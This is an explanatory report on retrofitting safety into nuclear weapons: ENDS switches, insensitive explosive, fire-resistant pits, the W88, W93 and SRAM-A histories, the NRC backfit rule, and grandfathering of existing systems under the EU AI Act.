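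Engineers prefer two moderately reliable links to one extremely reliable link because they have some hope of testing the moderately reliable ones. By the usual statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that a part fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. Wolfgang's estimate for the latter is lower, tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but that is still far more than the laboratories would ever make.

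The multiplication is valid only if the links fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several protections counted as independent, and a small proportion of these makes a large difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of each link's failures come from a cause that also disables the other link:

- Shared failures occur at 1% of one in 1,000, which is one in 100,000.
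- Separate failures of both links occur at 0.00099 times 0.00099, which is just under one in a million.
- Together they come to about 1.1 in 100,000, or eleven times the limit.

Nearly all of that total comes from the shared cause. Adding a third link with the same weakness would barely reduce it, because the event that disabled two links would disable all three. To keep shared causes from adding more than a tenth to the one-in-a-million figure, the engineers would have to limit them to one in every 10,000 of a link's failures, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure so small a share.

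The Goldsboro accident of 1961 showed how a crash can defeat several protections at once. Weaver cites a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, who found that the aircraft's break-up and the fall had damaged or operated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of the bombs. Only a low-voltage switch still prevented detonation. Multiplying the four mechanisms' small failure probabilities would have given a reassuring number with very little connection to the bomb's actual safety.

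The design of ENDS deals with part of this problem. The two strong links respond to different signals from different sources, so a fault that imitates one signal is unlikely to imitate the other. Fire is the most obvious cause that could destroy both links, and the weak link is meant to make the weapon harmless before that happens. But a weak link doesn't correct a manufacturing error that affects both strong links, or a mistaken belief shared by their designers. The old assumption about soldered joints was such a belief, and designers had relied on it across the stockpile.

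Sandia's own safety engineers were wary of the numbers. Stevens and a colleague at the laboratory's Livermore branch agreed not to assign probabilities in their safety analyses. Stevens wanted to be able to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave, and invite sceptics to prove him wrong.

Drell and colleagues called ENDS a technical solution to the problem of premature arming and thought it well suited to probabilistic analysis. They also cautioned that it is "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a risk of one in a million or one in a billion has been achieved. They advised finding the largest remaining sources of risk and looking for technology that removes them. Weaver goes further, claiming that a properly implemented ENDS design can assure the required levels whatever the type of accident. His claim depends on the subsystems being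 truly independent. Nobody can fully verify that, and he concedes that independence gets harder to achieve as designs grow more complex. The one-in-a-million figure seems most useful as a design target. Engineers could see from it that one good switch wasn't enough and that they needed two different ones, even though no test could confirm that they had met the target.

### Fitting ENDS to an old bomb

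Engineers added each of the inertial switches of 1959 to an existing arming line. ENDS requires much more change to an old weapon because it depends on the whole layout. The barrier has to enclose every detonation-critical part, and any wire that enters without passing through the strong links defeats its purpose. Engineers can group those parts together and route all the power through the strong links in a new design, but in an old one the parts are wherever an earlier team found convenient, so enclosing them probably means replacing much of the firing system.

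Adding strong links also requires space. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The history of nuclear weapon safety devices*, observed that many early weapons had no strong links and not enough room in the firing system to add them. They saw micromachining, which makes very small mechanical parts, as a way to make strong links that would fit.

The weak link is also difficult to add to an existing weapon because it has to be a part the weapon cannot work without. An engineer has to replace a working part with one that does the same job but fails at the right temperature. An old aircraft may also need new equipment, as the F-4 did.

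Testing cannot make up for much of this. Donnell explains that proving a finished part will behave safely in an accident often means destroying it, so the laboratories have to build safety in, with special controls on how the factory makes each critical part. The old components kept in a retrofitted weapon were presumably made before those controls existed.

According to Weaver, almost every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed some alteration to meet ENDS fully, and both the Defense Department and the weapons laboratories were reluctant to pay for such drastic work. ENDS therefore spread mostly through replacement, one weapon type at a time, as new designs arrived and old ones were retired or modernised.

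ENDS spread slowly through the stockpile. Sandia developed it in 1972, and the first weapons with it entered the stockpile in 1977. Drell and colleagues reported that 52% of weapons had it at the start of 1990, an average gain of about four percentage points a year. The other 48% were waiting for retirement or modernisation and did not meet the safety criteria, 22 years after Walske's letter. The panel saw no technical reason for the delay and recommended fitting ENDS to every weapon.

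The stockpile has since shrunk a great deal, and the share with ENDS rises whenever an old weapon without it is retired, even if no other weapon is modified. Wolfgang wrote in 2012 that all modern weapon systems in the stockpile follow ENDS principles. The Department of Defense states in the 2020 edition of its handbook that all American warheads meet the criteria for both normal and abnormal environments, though not every type has every available safety feature. It gives no current percentage for ENDS and doesn't publish the analysis behind its assurance, so outsiders have to take the claim largely on trust. Specialists outside government don't seem especially worried. Weaver cites a 2012 workshop held by two American scientific organisations, where most participants were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads and thought security and cost more pressing.

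Donnell noted in 2011 that many safety components in the stockpile were still first-generation devices from the 1970s. The government now replaces them mainly during life extension programmes, which refurbish an existing weapon and often have to reuse its nuclear material and other parts. The programme for the B61-12 bomb included new strong links and weak links, but its managers set aside more substantial safety proposals because of their cost and development time.

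## Safety features an existing warhead has no room for

A safety feature added to a finished design has to fit within the design's margin, which is the space, weight, energy or performance a system has beyond what its job requires. A tractor has margin for a rollover bar, for example, if its axle is strong enough to carry one. Enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) needed fairly little margin because it changed a warhead's electrical parts and left the explosive and the plutonium alone. Stopping the explosive from going off in a crash takes far more margin, and missile warheads have hardly any.

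Designers deliberately used the available weight and space in existing warheads for performance. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the full report of the Drell panel, explains that Cold War programmes gave priority to the most yield for a warhead's weight and the most payload and range for a missile. Safety seemed less urgent, partly because officials thought the weapons were already safe enough. In its 2008 fact sheet *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons*, Sandia similarly admitted that strict limits on mass and volume had "precluded perfect implementation" of its safety principles.

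### A safer explosive that takes up more room

ENDS cannot stop a crash or fire from detonating a weapon's high explosive directly. The panel estimated that such a detonation could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind with plutonium, compared with about one square kilometre for a fire without a detonation. The area is larger because the explosion turns the plutonium into particles fine enough to inhale. Published estimates of the clean-up cost exceeded half a billion dollars.

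Explosions have scattered plutonium in at least two aircraft crashes. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a brief for a campaign group critical of the weapons laboratories, lists those at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968.

Insensitive high explosive (IHE) makes such an explosion much less likely. According to Drell and colleagues, conventional explosive detonates at an impact speed of about 100 miles per hour, and IHE at 1,200 to 1,300. Many aircraft crash at more than 100 miles per hour, but very few reach 1,200. However, IHE has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a designer needs about 50 percent more of it by weight to get the same energy.

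The explosive surrounds the weapon's plutonium core, or pit, and has to compress it evenly to start the nuclear reaction. Replacing conventional explosive with insensitive high explosive (IHE) therefore means redesigning the nuclear part of the weapon. IHE takes up more space, which makes the warhead bigger and heavier, and the pit has to work with a material that behaves differently. Some specialists have doubted whether a weapon designed around conventional explosive could take IHE at all, according to *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013), the AAAS and Union of Concerned Scientists summary of the 2012 workshop that Weaver cites.

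Nuclear artillery shells had the least room of any weapon. They had to fit the Army's gun barrels, which were 155 millimetres or 8 inches wide. Designers couldn't make the shells wider, so using IHE would have greatly reduced their performance. IHE first entered the stockpile in 1979, but at the start of 1990 only 25% of weapons had it, about half the share with ENDS. The panel attributed the low figure to decisions that artillery shells and the Navy's submarine missiles could not accommodate IHE.

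### The 1983 choice for the W88

The Navy had more freedom than the Army. Its new submarine missile, the Trident II, was considerably larger than earlier ones, and Drell and colleagues say its new warhead, the W88, could have used either insensitive high explosive (IHE) or conventional explosive. The Senate Armed Services Committee had urged in 1978 that all future nuclear weapons use IHE. In 1983 the Defense and Energy Departments agreed to use it in new weapons unless system design or operational requirements required the smaller conventional charge. That year officials chose conventional explosive for the W88.

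They wanted the missile to fly as far as possible with a full load of eight warheads. With IHE, they would have had to accept one of these:

- the same range and eight warheads, each with a modestly lower yield;
- the same yield and eight warheads, but perhaps 10% less range;
- the same range and yield, but seven warheads.

All three would have left the Navy with a formidable missile. But a shorter range meant reaching fewer targets or confining the submarines to a smaller patrol area, and officials considered the safety benefit insignificant because they believed Navy warheads stayed in isolated, carefully protected places. That argument is fair for a submarine at sea but weaker for the roads and docks a warhead passes through on the way there.

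The W88 is an unusual case for this report because its designers had room for insensitive high explosive when they started. They used that room for range and payload instead, so adding the explosive later would have meant giving up some of that performance.

### The rocket motor next to the warheads

A submarine's hull limits how long its missiles can be. To fit three rocket stages into that length, the Trident II's designers put the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor instead of on top of it. They also gave the motor a high-energy propellant that can detonate. The safer alternative catches fire about as easily but is extremely hard to detonate. The panel calculated that using it in the third stage alone would reduce the missile's range by 100 to 150 nautical miles, less than 4% of the maximum. AAAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that changing all three stages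 would reduce the range by 8%.

The panel worried about an accident while a crane was loading the missile into a submarine. If the motor detonated, fragments could hit the sides of the warheads in several places at once. The one-point safety standard covers a detonation that starts at a single point, so meeting it didn't establish how the warheads would behave in such an accident.

The Navy's standard procedure was to load missiles with the warheads already attached. The panel pointed out that attaching them afterwards would remove this particular danger without needing any margin. According to Mello, the Navy made the change, and Drell then thought there was "no worry" left about a warhead exploding at the dock. This is a procedural restriction, like the tractor driver's rule about slopes, but a loading procedure at a guarded naval base is much easier to enforce.

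Drell and colleagues also noted that a change in military requirements could make room for safety features. They expected arms treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With fewer warheads, a missile could carry ones with insensitive high explosive, use the safer propellant and still fly farther than the existing missile. By 1990, production of the W88 had stopped because the plant that made its pits was shut, and the panel asked whether the government should use the pause to redesign the weapon.

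The government decided not to put insensitive high explosive in the W88 warhead. Mello quotes congressional testimony from May 1993 in which John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, said that the change would not be worth its cost of more than $3 billion. A week later Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile programme, testified that there would be "no gain in safety". Deutch's argument is more believable, because a less sensitive explosive must reduce the danger somewhere in a warhead's life, even if by too little to justify the price.

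### A pit that survives a fuel fire

The fire-resistant pit is a third such feature. Its heat-resistant shell holds in the plutonium even after the metal melts. The panel reported that such pits could withstand an aircraft fuel fire, at about 1,000°C, for several hours. They may fail in burning missile propellant. The shell breaks apart if the explosive detonates, so a fire-resistant pit is mainly useful in a weapon that already has IHE.

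Mello argues that this makes the special pit a poor investment. An explosion contaminates roughly a hundred times the area of a fire, so he estimates that IHE removes about 99% of the plutonium danger and the special pit removes part of the remaining 1%. This assumes that fires and explosions are equally common, but his accident history includes six fires at American air bases in which warheads burned without exploding, and two accidents with explosions. If each explosion contaminates a hundred times the area of a fire, those two accidents still account for about 97% of the contamination, so his conclusion holds up reasonably well.

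The Air Force reached a similar judgement about bombs and cruise missiles that already had ENDS and IHE, estimating in its response to the panel that the risks of fitting the new pits would outweigh the benefit. In 2012 only the B83 bomb and the W87, a warhead for land-based missiles, had the new pits. By then, IHE was in the W87 and every weapon that aircraft carried, but not in the Navy's W76 and W88 or in the W78, the other land-based missile warhead.

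### Changing a warhead without exploding one

Proving that a redesigned warhead works is as hard as finding room for the new feature. Before the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in the early 1990s, a laboratory could check a new design by setting off a warhead underground. Mello cites an estimate by the weapons physicist Ray Kidder that, for each type of warhead, proving a fire-resistant pit would take about three nuclear tests and proving IHE about six.

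Engineers can still calculate how often a switch fails by testing many copies to destruction, but they cannot do this with the nuclear explosive package, the part of the weapon that contains the explosive and the nuclear material. Instead, they test mock versions without a nuclear explosion, calculate the rest, and compare the results with records of past tests. AAAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists report that officials assume this package is 100% reliable, and that any change has to keep it at 100%.

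To support that judgement, the laboratories compare performance margin with uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that the first stage of a weapon is expected to release 20% more energy than it needs to set off the second, and that this estimate is uncertain by 10%. Engineers can be confident that the weapon will work. If a safer explosive leaves the expected energy unchanged but raises the uncertainty to 25%, they can no longer be confident, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the weapon. The designers of a new warhead can allow for the extra uncertainty by building in more margin, but that usually makes the weapon larger or heavier.

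Old test records help most when a proposed change resembles something the laboratories once tested. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made pits from wrought metal, but Los Alamos, which took over the work after the plant closed, casts them. The laboratories trust the new pits partly because earlier nuclear tests included cast ones. A wholly new safety device inside the package would have no such test record.

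Calculations can also reveal dangers in warheads the laboratories tested long ago, as three-dimensional calculations reported in 1990 did. Supercomputers at least a hundred times more powerful than earlier ones made those calculations possible. Drell and colleagues called the older two-dimensional models inadequate and sometimes misleading about how a real explosion might start. Their panel kept its discussion of particular weapons secret.

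Supporters of redesign can fairly say that better computing revealed a risk that years of testing had missed. Sceptics can reply that experts had also trusted the two-dimensional models until better ones became available. The laboratories' calculations are much better now than in 1990, but without new nuclear tests they can ultimately be checked only against data from old ones.

### The dispute over safer warheads

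The laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds American warheads, have long wanted more safety features inside the weapon. By 2012, NNSA's minimum goals for every refurbishment after the W76 included replacing conventional explosive with IHE. One reason was a shortage of special cells at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. Workers there can handle weapons with conventional explosive only in these cells, which are designed to contain an accidental blast. The shortage had delayed work, and a stockpile that used only IHE would avoid the problem.

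Critics think the benefit is too small. Mello argues that retiring old weapons and taking bombs off alert aircraft had already removed most of the danger, and that making thousands of new pits would put workers at risk. As an advocate, he was inclined to see the problem as solved. In 1995, for example, he wrote that the government was retiring the W78, which was still in service 25 years later. But his point about manufacturing is serious, because workers would handle plutonium every day to prevent the rare accidents that IHE guards against.

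Drell's own change of position is more telling. In 1990 he and his colleagues recommended IHE and fire-resistant pits for every nuclear weapon loaded onto an aircraft. A few years later, after testing had ended, he and Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer who had insisted on a safety switch for the Mk 49, advised that without follow-on tests "hardware modifications must be avoided" (quoted by Mello). They thought continued testing could make the weapons safer but that a worldwide test ban would do more good, and under a ban they didn't want anyone to alter a proven nuclear package.

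They still saw ways to protect the Trident warheads from the outside. The Navy could put a blast shield around the third-stage motor, change the motor's propellant, or remove the motor and carry four warheads instead of eight over the same distance.

Participants in the 2012 workshop were similarly divided. Some believed that two decades of research, together with old tests of similar features, now justified changes inside the package. Others wanted to change as little as possible. Several argued for measures outside the package, such as better transport vehicles, which could be ready in months or years and would not put reliability in doubt. Internal changes would take decades to reach the whole stockpile.

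Congress had already tried to get around the problem in 2004, when the House Appropriations Committee started the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design. NNSA gave it large performance margins so that engineers could add safety and security features without endangering its reliability. The first version was based on a warhead that the laboratories had tested but never deployed. NNSA then began to plan a family of such warheads, which some in Congress saw as a way of keeping the weapons complex in business, and the committee ended the programme after three or four years. One workshop participant had counted 56 official reasons for building the warhead. Others thought the programme might have survived if its supporters had presented it as a safety programme from the start.

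The critics seem to have the stronger argument when they oppose opening up a sound, tested warhead just to make its explosive safer, particularly one that spends most of its life on a submarine. Their case is weaker when a warhead has to be replaced anyway, because whichever explosive the government chooses, it must pay for a new warhead and prove that the warhead works.

### Old warheads refurbished, new ones with more room

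Recent American practice has roughly followed that line. NNSA wanted IHE in the refurbished W76, the most numerous American warhead, but the Navy refused, saying its warheads faced fewer dangers than Air Force bombs. The refurbishment was meant to extend the warhead's life by 30 years, so it will go without IHE for about that long. *NNSA Delivers First Mk4B Nuclear Warhead Reentry Body to the Navy* (Collins, 2026) reports that in May 2026 NNSA completed the first W76 unit with a new reentry body, the shell that protects the warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Engineers improved the shell but left the space inside the warhead much as it was.

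The W88 has also been refurbished, and Pantex finished the last unit in November 2025. Homeland Security News Wire's *As W88 Production Ends, Sandia Looks to Next Phase* describes a programme that addressed ageing and renewed key non-nuclear parts. That work was closer to repair than to the redesign that insensitive high explosive (IHE) would require.

The W87-1 is due to replace the W78, which has neither insensitive high explosive nor a fire-resistant pit. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter in the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, gives about 2030 as the expected date for the first W87-1. The name identifies it as a variant of the W87, which has both features, so its designers presumably started with a package that had room for them. But it needs newly made pits, and Los Alamos produced the first one fit for the stockpile in October 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL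 Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*.

The Navy's next warhead, the W93, is a more ambitious attempt to recover the lost margin. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports it, argues that the W93's designers won't face the W88's trade-off because technology has improved since the 1980s. Better electronics may well free some space, but a pound of IHE holds no more energy than it did then, so any extra explosive would still need room. That room is more likely to come from the way the Navy is developing the warhead, alongside a new reentry body and an updated missile, which lets engineers fit the three to one another. Experts in a Physics Today article on the programme called IHE a likely improvement, and it would be odd to design a new warhead for safety without it.

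NNSA doesn't plan to test the W93 with a nuclear explosion. Its nuclear package will follow a design that the laboratories once tested at full yield, as Exchange Monitor (2024) reports, while most other parts will be new. Los Alamos National Laboratory says it is updating the tested nuclear components with modern manufacturing and advanced materials. The old test is still good evidence, but the weapon tested was not identical to the W93.

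A lack of evidence may also make a warhead larger. Leone (2024) reports in *Late delivery of new underground testing lab might not affect design* that an important x-ray machine was running three years late. Los Alamos officials said the delay would not necessarily lead to a "bigger, more massive" W93, which suggests that someone had considered that possibility. The laboratory's director thought the machine mattered more for studying how plutonium ages in existing warheads.

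On September 24, 2026, the Navy announced that the W93 had entered engineering and manufacturing development, when engineers complete the production design and show that factories can build it. *U.S. Navy Advances New W93 Nuclear Warhead for Trident Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (Satam, 2026) adds that Sandia had recently launched a small rocket to check its computer models against measurements, and that the first flight test of the W93 should follow about two years later. A flight test can show whether the reentry body and electronics survive the flight, but the Navy will have to rely on the old test and the laboratories' calculations for the nuclear explosion.

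## Deciding whether an old system must meet a new requirement

In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president at Sandia, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that every nuclear weapon then carried by American aircraft did not meet current safety standards for accidents. He proposed that over ten years the government either retire seven types of weapon or retrofit them with strong links and weak links, and replace four others with newer designs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints the letter and some of the correspondence that followed.

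Fowler explained that the designers of most of these weapons had expected them to sit in storage bunkers for long periods between brief trips. By the early 1960s the military was keeping many of them on alert aircraft instead, close to fuel and faulty wiring. Until the government could change the weapons, Fowler wanted it to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and limit alert duty to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

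Sandia's engineers had worked out the safer design two years earlier. The government now had to decide whether weapons that met the old requirements must also meet the new ones.

### The objections inside Sandia

The proposal began with Bob Peurifoy, who had recently become Sandia's director of weapon development. In February 1974 a colleague presented it to the laboratory's top managers. Stevens reports that their reactions ranged from indifference to direct opposition. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, led the opposition.

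They argued that recommending a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect. Fowler's letter contains a partial answer, which is that an engineer who designed a bomb for a bunker made no mistake when the Air Force later parked it under a fuelled aircraft. Sandia had also made real errors, such as trusting soldered joints to open in a fire, but keeping quiet about them would have spared the laboratory embarrassment while leaving the public at the same risk of an accident. Silence could also have damaged Sandia's reputation. In 1989 Peurifoy had the laboratory's lawyers investigate whether it had warned the government adequately over the years. They concluded that it had, which would presumably have been harder to show without letters like Fowler's.

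Cook and Narath also said that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones. This was a better argument, and Fowler accepted it for four of his eleven entries. Its strength depends on how soon the replacements would arrive. A government paper of April 1975, reprinted in the same Sandia report, warned that any weapon whose development started then would not enter the stockpile before 1980.

Finally, they argued that a retrofit programme would use up money better spent on research. This argument had some merit, because research had produced ENDS. If Sandia had spent 1968 to 1972 retrofitting old bombs, it might not have had a good safety system to install in them. But research improves safety only once someone fits the results to a weapon, and planners later found that upgrades to the B61 bomb could mostly use parts already in production. Peurifoy himself conceded in 1977 that if new weapons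 came quickly, the laboratories could avoid diverting resources to "less capable, existing weapons". The case for research therefore also depended on how soon the replacements would arrive.

The opponents won the argument inside Sandia. Fowler and Peurifoy took the proposal to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the weapons programme in Washington, and got little response. They then put their concerns in a formal letter to create a record.

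### What waiting for the replacement costs

The value of a retrofit depends heavily on when the system will be replaced. Suppose an old system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost $10 billion, and a $40 million retrofit would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. The retrofit reduces expected losses from $10 million to $1 million a year, saving $9 million for every year the system stays in service.

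- If the replacement arrives in 3 years, the retrofit saves $27 million and does not pay.
- If the replacement slips to 10 years, the retrofit saves $90 million and pays for itself more than twice over.

The break-even point is a little under four and a half years. Discounting, which gives less weight to later savings, changes this only moderately. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the ten-year saving falls to about $63 million, which still covers the cost.

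Owners don't usually know when a replacement will arrive. If the only possibilities are three years and ten, the retrofit is worthwhile on average unless the owner is at least 79% sure that the replacement will arrive in three, and that much confidence is rarely justified for large weapons programmes.

The calculation so far assumes that the retrofit is ready immediately. Sandia began developing a safety kit for the B28FI, one of the bombs in Fowler's letter, in April 1979, and expected the first kits to reach the Air Force in April 1983. With a four-year lead time, an owner who starts at once gets six years of protection, worth $54 million, before a replacement arrives in year ten. If the owner instead waits three years for the replacement, learns that it will be seven years late, and only then orders the kit, the kit arrives in year seven and gives three years of protection, worth $27 million.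 That is less than the retrofit costs, so by then the owner would be right to decide against it.

The accident probability is the weak part of the calculation. Sandia's safety engineers doubted that anyone could estimate it for an old weapon. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 and the retrofit cuts it to 1 in 100,000, the retrofit saves only $0.9 million a year, which doesn't justify the cost even over a ten-year delay. An owner should also subtract any risks the retrofit itself adds, such as the manufacturing hazards that Mello cited as an objection to new plutonium pits, though these would be much smaller for a replacement switch.

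### Fifteen years of studies

Stevens describes the Defense Department's response to Fowler's letter as mostly delay rather than rejection, with the department requesting detailed safety studies of each weapon. When Graves and Don Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, visited Sandia and saw its collection of burned and crushed hardware, they were reportedly angry.

In May 1975 the Pentagon approved a joint study of the whole stockpile, planned to last a year. Stevens thought highly of the technical work. The working groups used a single definition of modern safety standards, rated how each weapon's hardware would respond, and ranked possible accidents by severity and likelihood. Officials needed this information to decide which weapons to fix first, but not to grant Fowler's request to limit alert duty in the meantime. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separately studied ways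 to improve the stockpile, concentrating on control and leaving detonation safety to the joint study. They didn't give Sandia the results.

By 1978 the Department of Energy had a plan to modernise old weapons over eleven years. To keep the cost down, its planners considered how exposed the weapons were to hazards and proposed changing only some units of certain weapons. A warhead that might respond badly to a stray current, for example, was less of a worry if crews kept it apart from its missile in peacetime. The planners also preferred kits that crews could install in the field, because the factory had little spare capacity. The manager who forwarded the plan noted that nobody had yet requested the operating money for it.

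James Wade, Cotter's successor, replied in March 1979 that he supported work on several weapons, including the B28FI and the B61, but gave first priority to putting safety features into new weapons. The House Armed Services Committee panel later identified this letter as the original statement of a policy that put producing new weapons ahead of improving old ones. The panel found that many weapons below current standards had stayed in the stockpile because officials expected them to be replaced.

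The resulting effort became known as the Stockpile Improvement Program. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told the House committee that "the requested funding was not included in the budget". Funding problems delayed the B28FI kit by a year. Work on the W31, an Army missile warhead, stalled because the Army and the Department of Energy wanted different modifications. They set up a joint study in 1979, but two years later Sandia still couldn't commit to a delivery date.

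The programme led engineers to rebuild the B61-1 bomb as the B61-7, with a strong link and insensitive high explosive. The Pentagon accepted the design in 1985, eleven years after Fowler's letter. Sandia's briefings, which had reached about 5,000 people by 1990, also led the Air Force to improve firefighting at bomber bases and change how crews started the engines of B-52s on alert. But an Air Force consultant, Harold Smith, advised that old weapons would predictably fail safe in an accident because short circuits would cut off the power. Sandia's burn tests had contradicted that assumption a decade earlier.

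The B53 bomb, another weapon that Fowler wanted retired or retrofitted, remained in service until the government began replacing it around the start of 1997.

### The SRAM-A and its cancelled successors

The SRAM-A missile shows what can happen when the replacement never comes. Its warhead was on Fowler's list of weapons to retire or retrofit. In 1979 Wade put off any modification until the Air Force had finished a safety review and a study of a successor missile, the ASALM. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, the Air Force had already lost one intended successor by then, and it lost the ASALM the following year. The full sequence was:

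- In 1978 the Air Force gave up the SRAM B, an improved version with a different warhead, after the cancellation of the B-1A bomber that was to carry it.
- In 1980 the government cancelled the ASALM.
- In September 1991 it cancelled the SRAM II, which the Los Angeles Times (1991) described as a $2.2 billion programme. Savannah River National Laboratory (2013) dates the decision to President George H. W. Bush's address of September 27.

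Officials also abandoned a minimum upgrade to the existing warhead, according to Stevens's timeline. Each decision to wait may have looked reasonable at the time, because a new missile was always on the way. By the end of the 1980s, the government did not expect the SRAM II to replace the old missile completely before 1998, 24 years after Fowler's letter.

In February 1988 Peurifoy asked the Department of Energy to bring the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body for such questions, to Sandia for a briefing on older weapons. He got no reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the department's under-secretary that March. Early in 1989 Welber also signed a letter about it, after softening the wording and redirecting it to a less senior official, but got no answer.

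In April 1989, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia and heard Peurifoy's briefing. He asked whether the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, had heard it too. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and offered to bring it up with him. Gordon Moe, who had led a review of the Energy Department's safety management, soon briefed both Watkins and the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney.

The Council's safety committee ordered a study of the SRAM-A that autumn. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who wrote its terms, required specific probability estimates. Sandia held that nobody could predict how the old hardware would behave in a fire, so requiring numbers before any change favoured leaving the missile where it was. Still, the analysts did produce estimates, and in July 1990 they confirmed that the missile's safety was inadequate.

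By then Cheney had taken the missile off alert. In May the directors of the weapons laboratories had told a Senate subcommittee, in unplanned testimony, that the missile should be removed from the alert bombers. The Roanoke Times (1990) described their advice as unanimous and said that it seemed to surprise both departments. One of the directors was Sandia's Narath, who had opposed the retrofit in 1974. Cheney issued the order in June as a temporary measure and made it permanent in December.

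Stevens calls it "nonsensical" to credit the directors with resolving the issue and gives more weight to luck, a leak to the press and Moe's persistence. That probably explains why Cheney knew of the problem, but the order came within weeks of the testimony and before the study was finished, so publicity seems to have determined the timing.

Cheney's order was close to what Fowler had asked for as a stopgap in 1974, and it required no new hardware. Bombers without their missiles were less ready to fight, but that was much easier to accept in 1990, with the Cold War ending. Still, the usual reasons for delaying a retrofit don't justify keeping the old system in its most dangerous use in the meantime. The missile left service in 1993, and none of its planned successors had replaced it, according to The Aviationist's *A Look Back at the AGM-69A Short-Range Attack Missile* (2025).

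### The backfit rule for American reactors

The officials arguing over the SRAM-A had no agreed rule about who had to prove what. For reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule (section 50.109 of its regulations) normally requires the commission to show that a change is worth the cost. The change must also increase protection substantially, so one with a very small benefit fails even if that benefit justifies the cost.

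Besides the price of the equipment, the regulator's staff have to consider the cost of shutting the plant down, the radiation dose to the workers who install the part, and any danger from making the plant more complicated. They also allow for differences in the type and age of plants. Age matters, as in the waiting calculation, because a plant with fewer years left to run benefits less from the change. A $40 million change that brings a benefit of $9 million a year makes sense for a plant with twenty years left but not for one with three. The regulator can also misjudge how many years are left, since operators often renew their licences.

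The Commission can skip the cost test for changes that only restore compliance and for changes necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety that the law requires for any plant. It must impose changes necessary for adequate protection whatever the cost, though the operator can usually choose among methods that would work. The Commission may also raise the level it regards as adequate. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it could be read as letting the Commission weigh costs even when setting that minimum. The Commission issued a corrected rule the next year.

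No formula defines adequate protection, so much depends on which category the Commission chooses. During the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, for example, operators lost electrical power and struggled to open the vents that relieve pressure in the containment, the structure around the reactor. In March 2012 the Commission responded by ordering American plants with similar containments to have reliable vents that could withstand such conditions. It classed the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't have to show that they were worth the money.

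The staff then proposed vents that would still work after the fuel had melted, with filters to catch radioactive particles. The calculations put the chance of a severe accident so low that the filters' estimated benefits were worth less than their cost. The staff still recommended the filters because of benefits that were hard to express in money, such as an extra layer of defence if other estimates proved wrong. In 2013 the Commission ordered the stronger vents, which it judged a substantial improvement worth the cost, but not the filters. It closed the matter in 2015 without requiring them. If the Commission had classed filters as necessary for adequate protection, plants would have had to install them regardless of the cost-benefit calculation.

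The rule gives owners some protection against a regulator that keeps changing its mind. It also puts the burden of proof on the regulator, which hurts safety when the risk is real but hard to measure. A reactor operator can supply decades of data on pumps and valves, but Sandia's evidence was only a few accidents and some charred circuit boards.

These tests may soon change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to overhaul its regulations and to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once a reactor is under construction. The order requires the Commission to issue final rules by November 2026.

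### Old systems under the EU AI Act

Legislators can also settle the matter in advance by grandfathering, which exempts existing systems from a new requirement for a time or for good. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this in Article 111. Many of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Others apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. For products already on the market, the main provisions are:

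- The Act's high-risk duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly.
- If a high-risk system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.
- Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring, apply to old and new systems alike. The American reactor rule similarly sets a minimum that every existing plant must meet.

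The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026 and moved them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery. The European Commission had proposed that the exemption follow the new dates, so the delay also exempts more systems. A hiring system first sold in October 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the original timetable, but now it can stay exempt indefinitely if its design doesn't change significantly. The amendment also gave providers of existing systems that generate images, sound, video or text a few extra months to start marking their output as artificial.

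The European Commission explained in its proposal for the amendment that the exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. A provider that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline may keep selling identical ones afterwards. An equivalent rule for tractors would have let manufacturers keep building old models without rollover bars.

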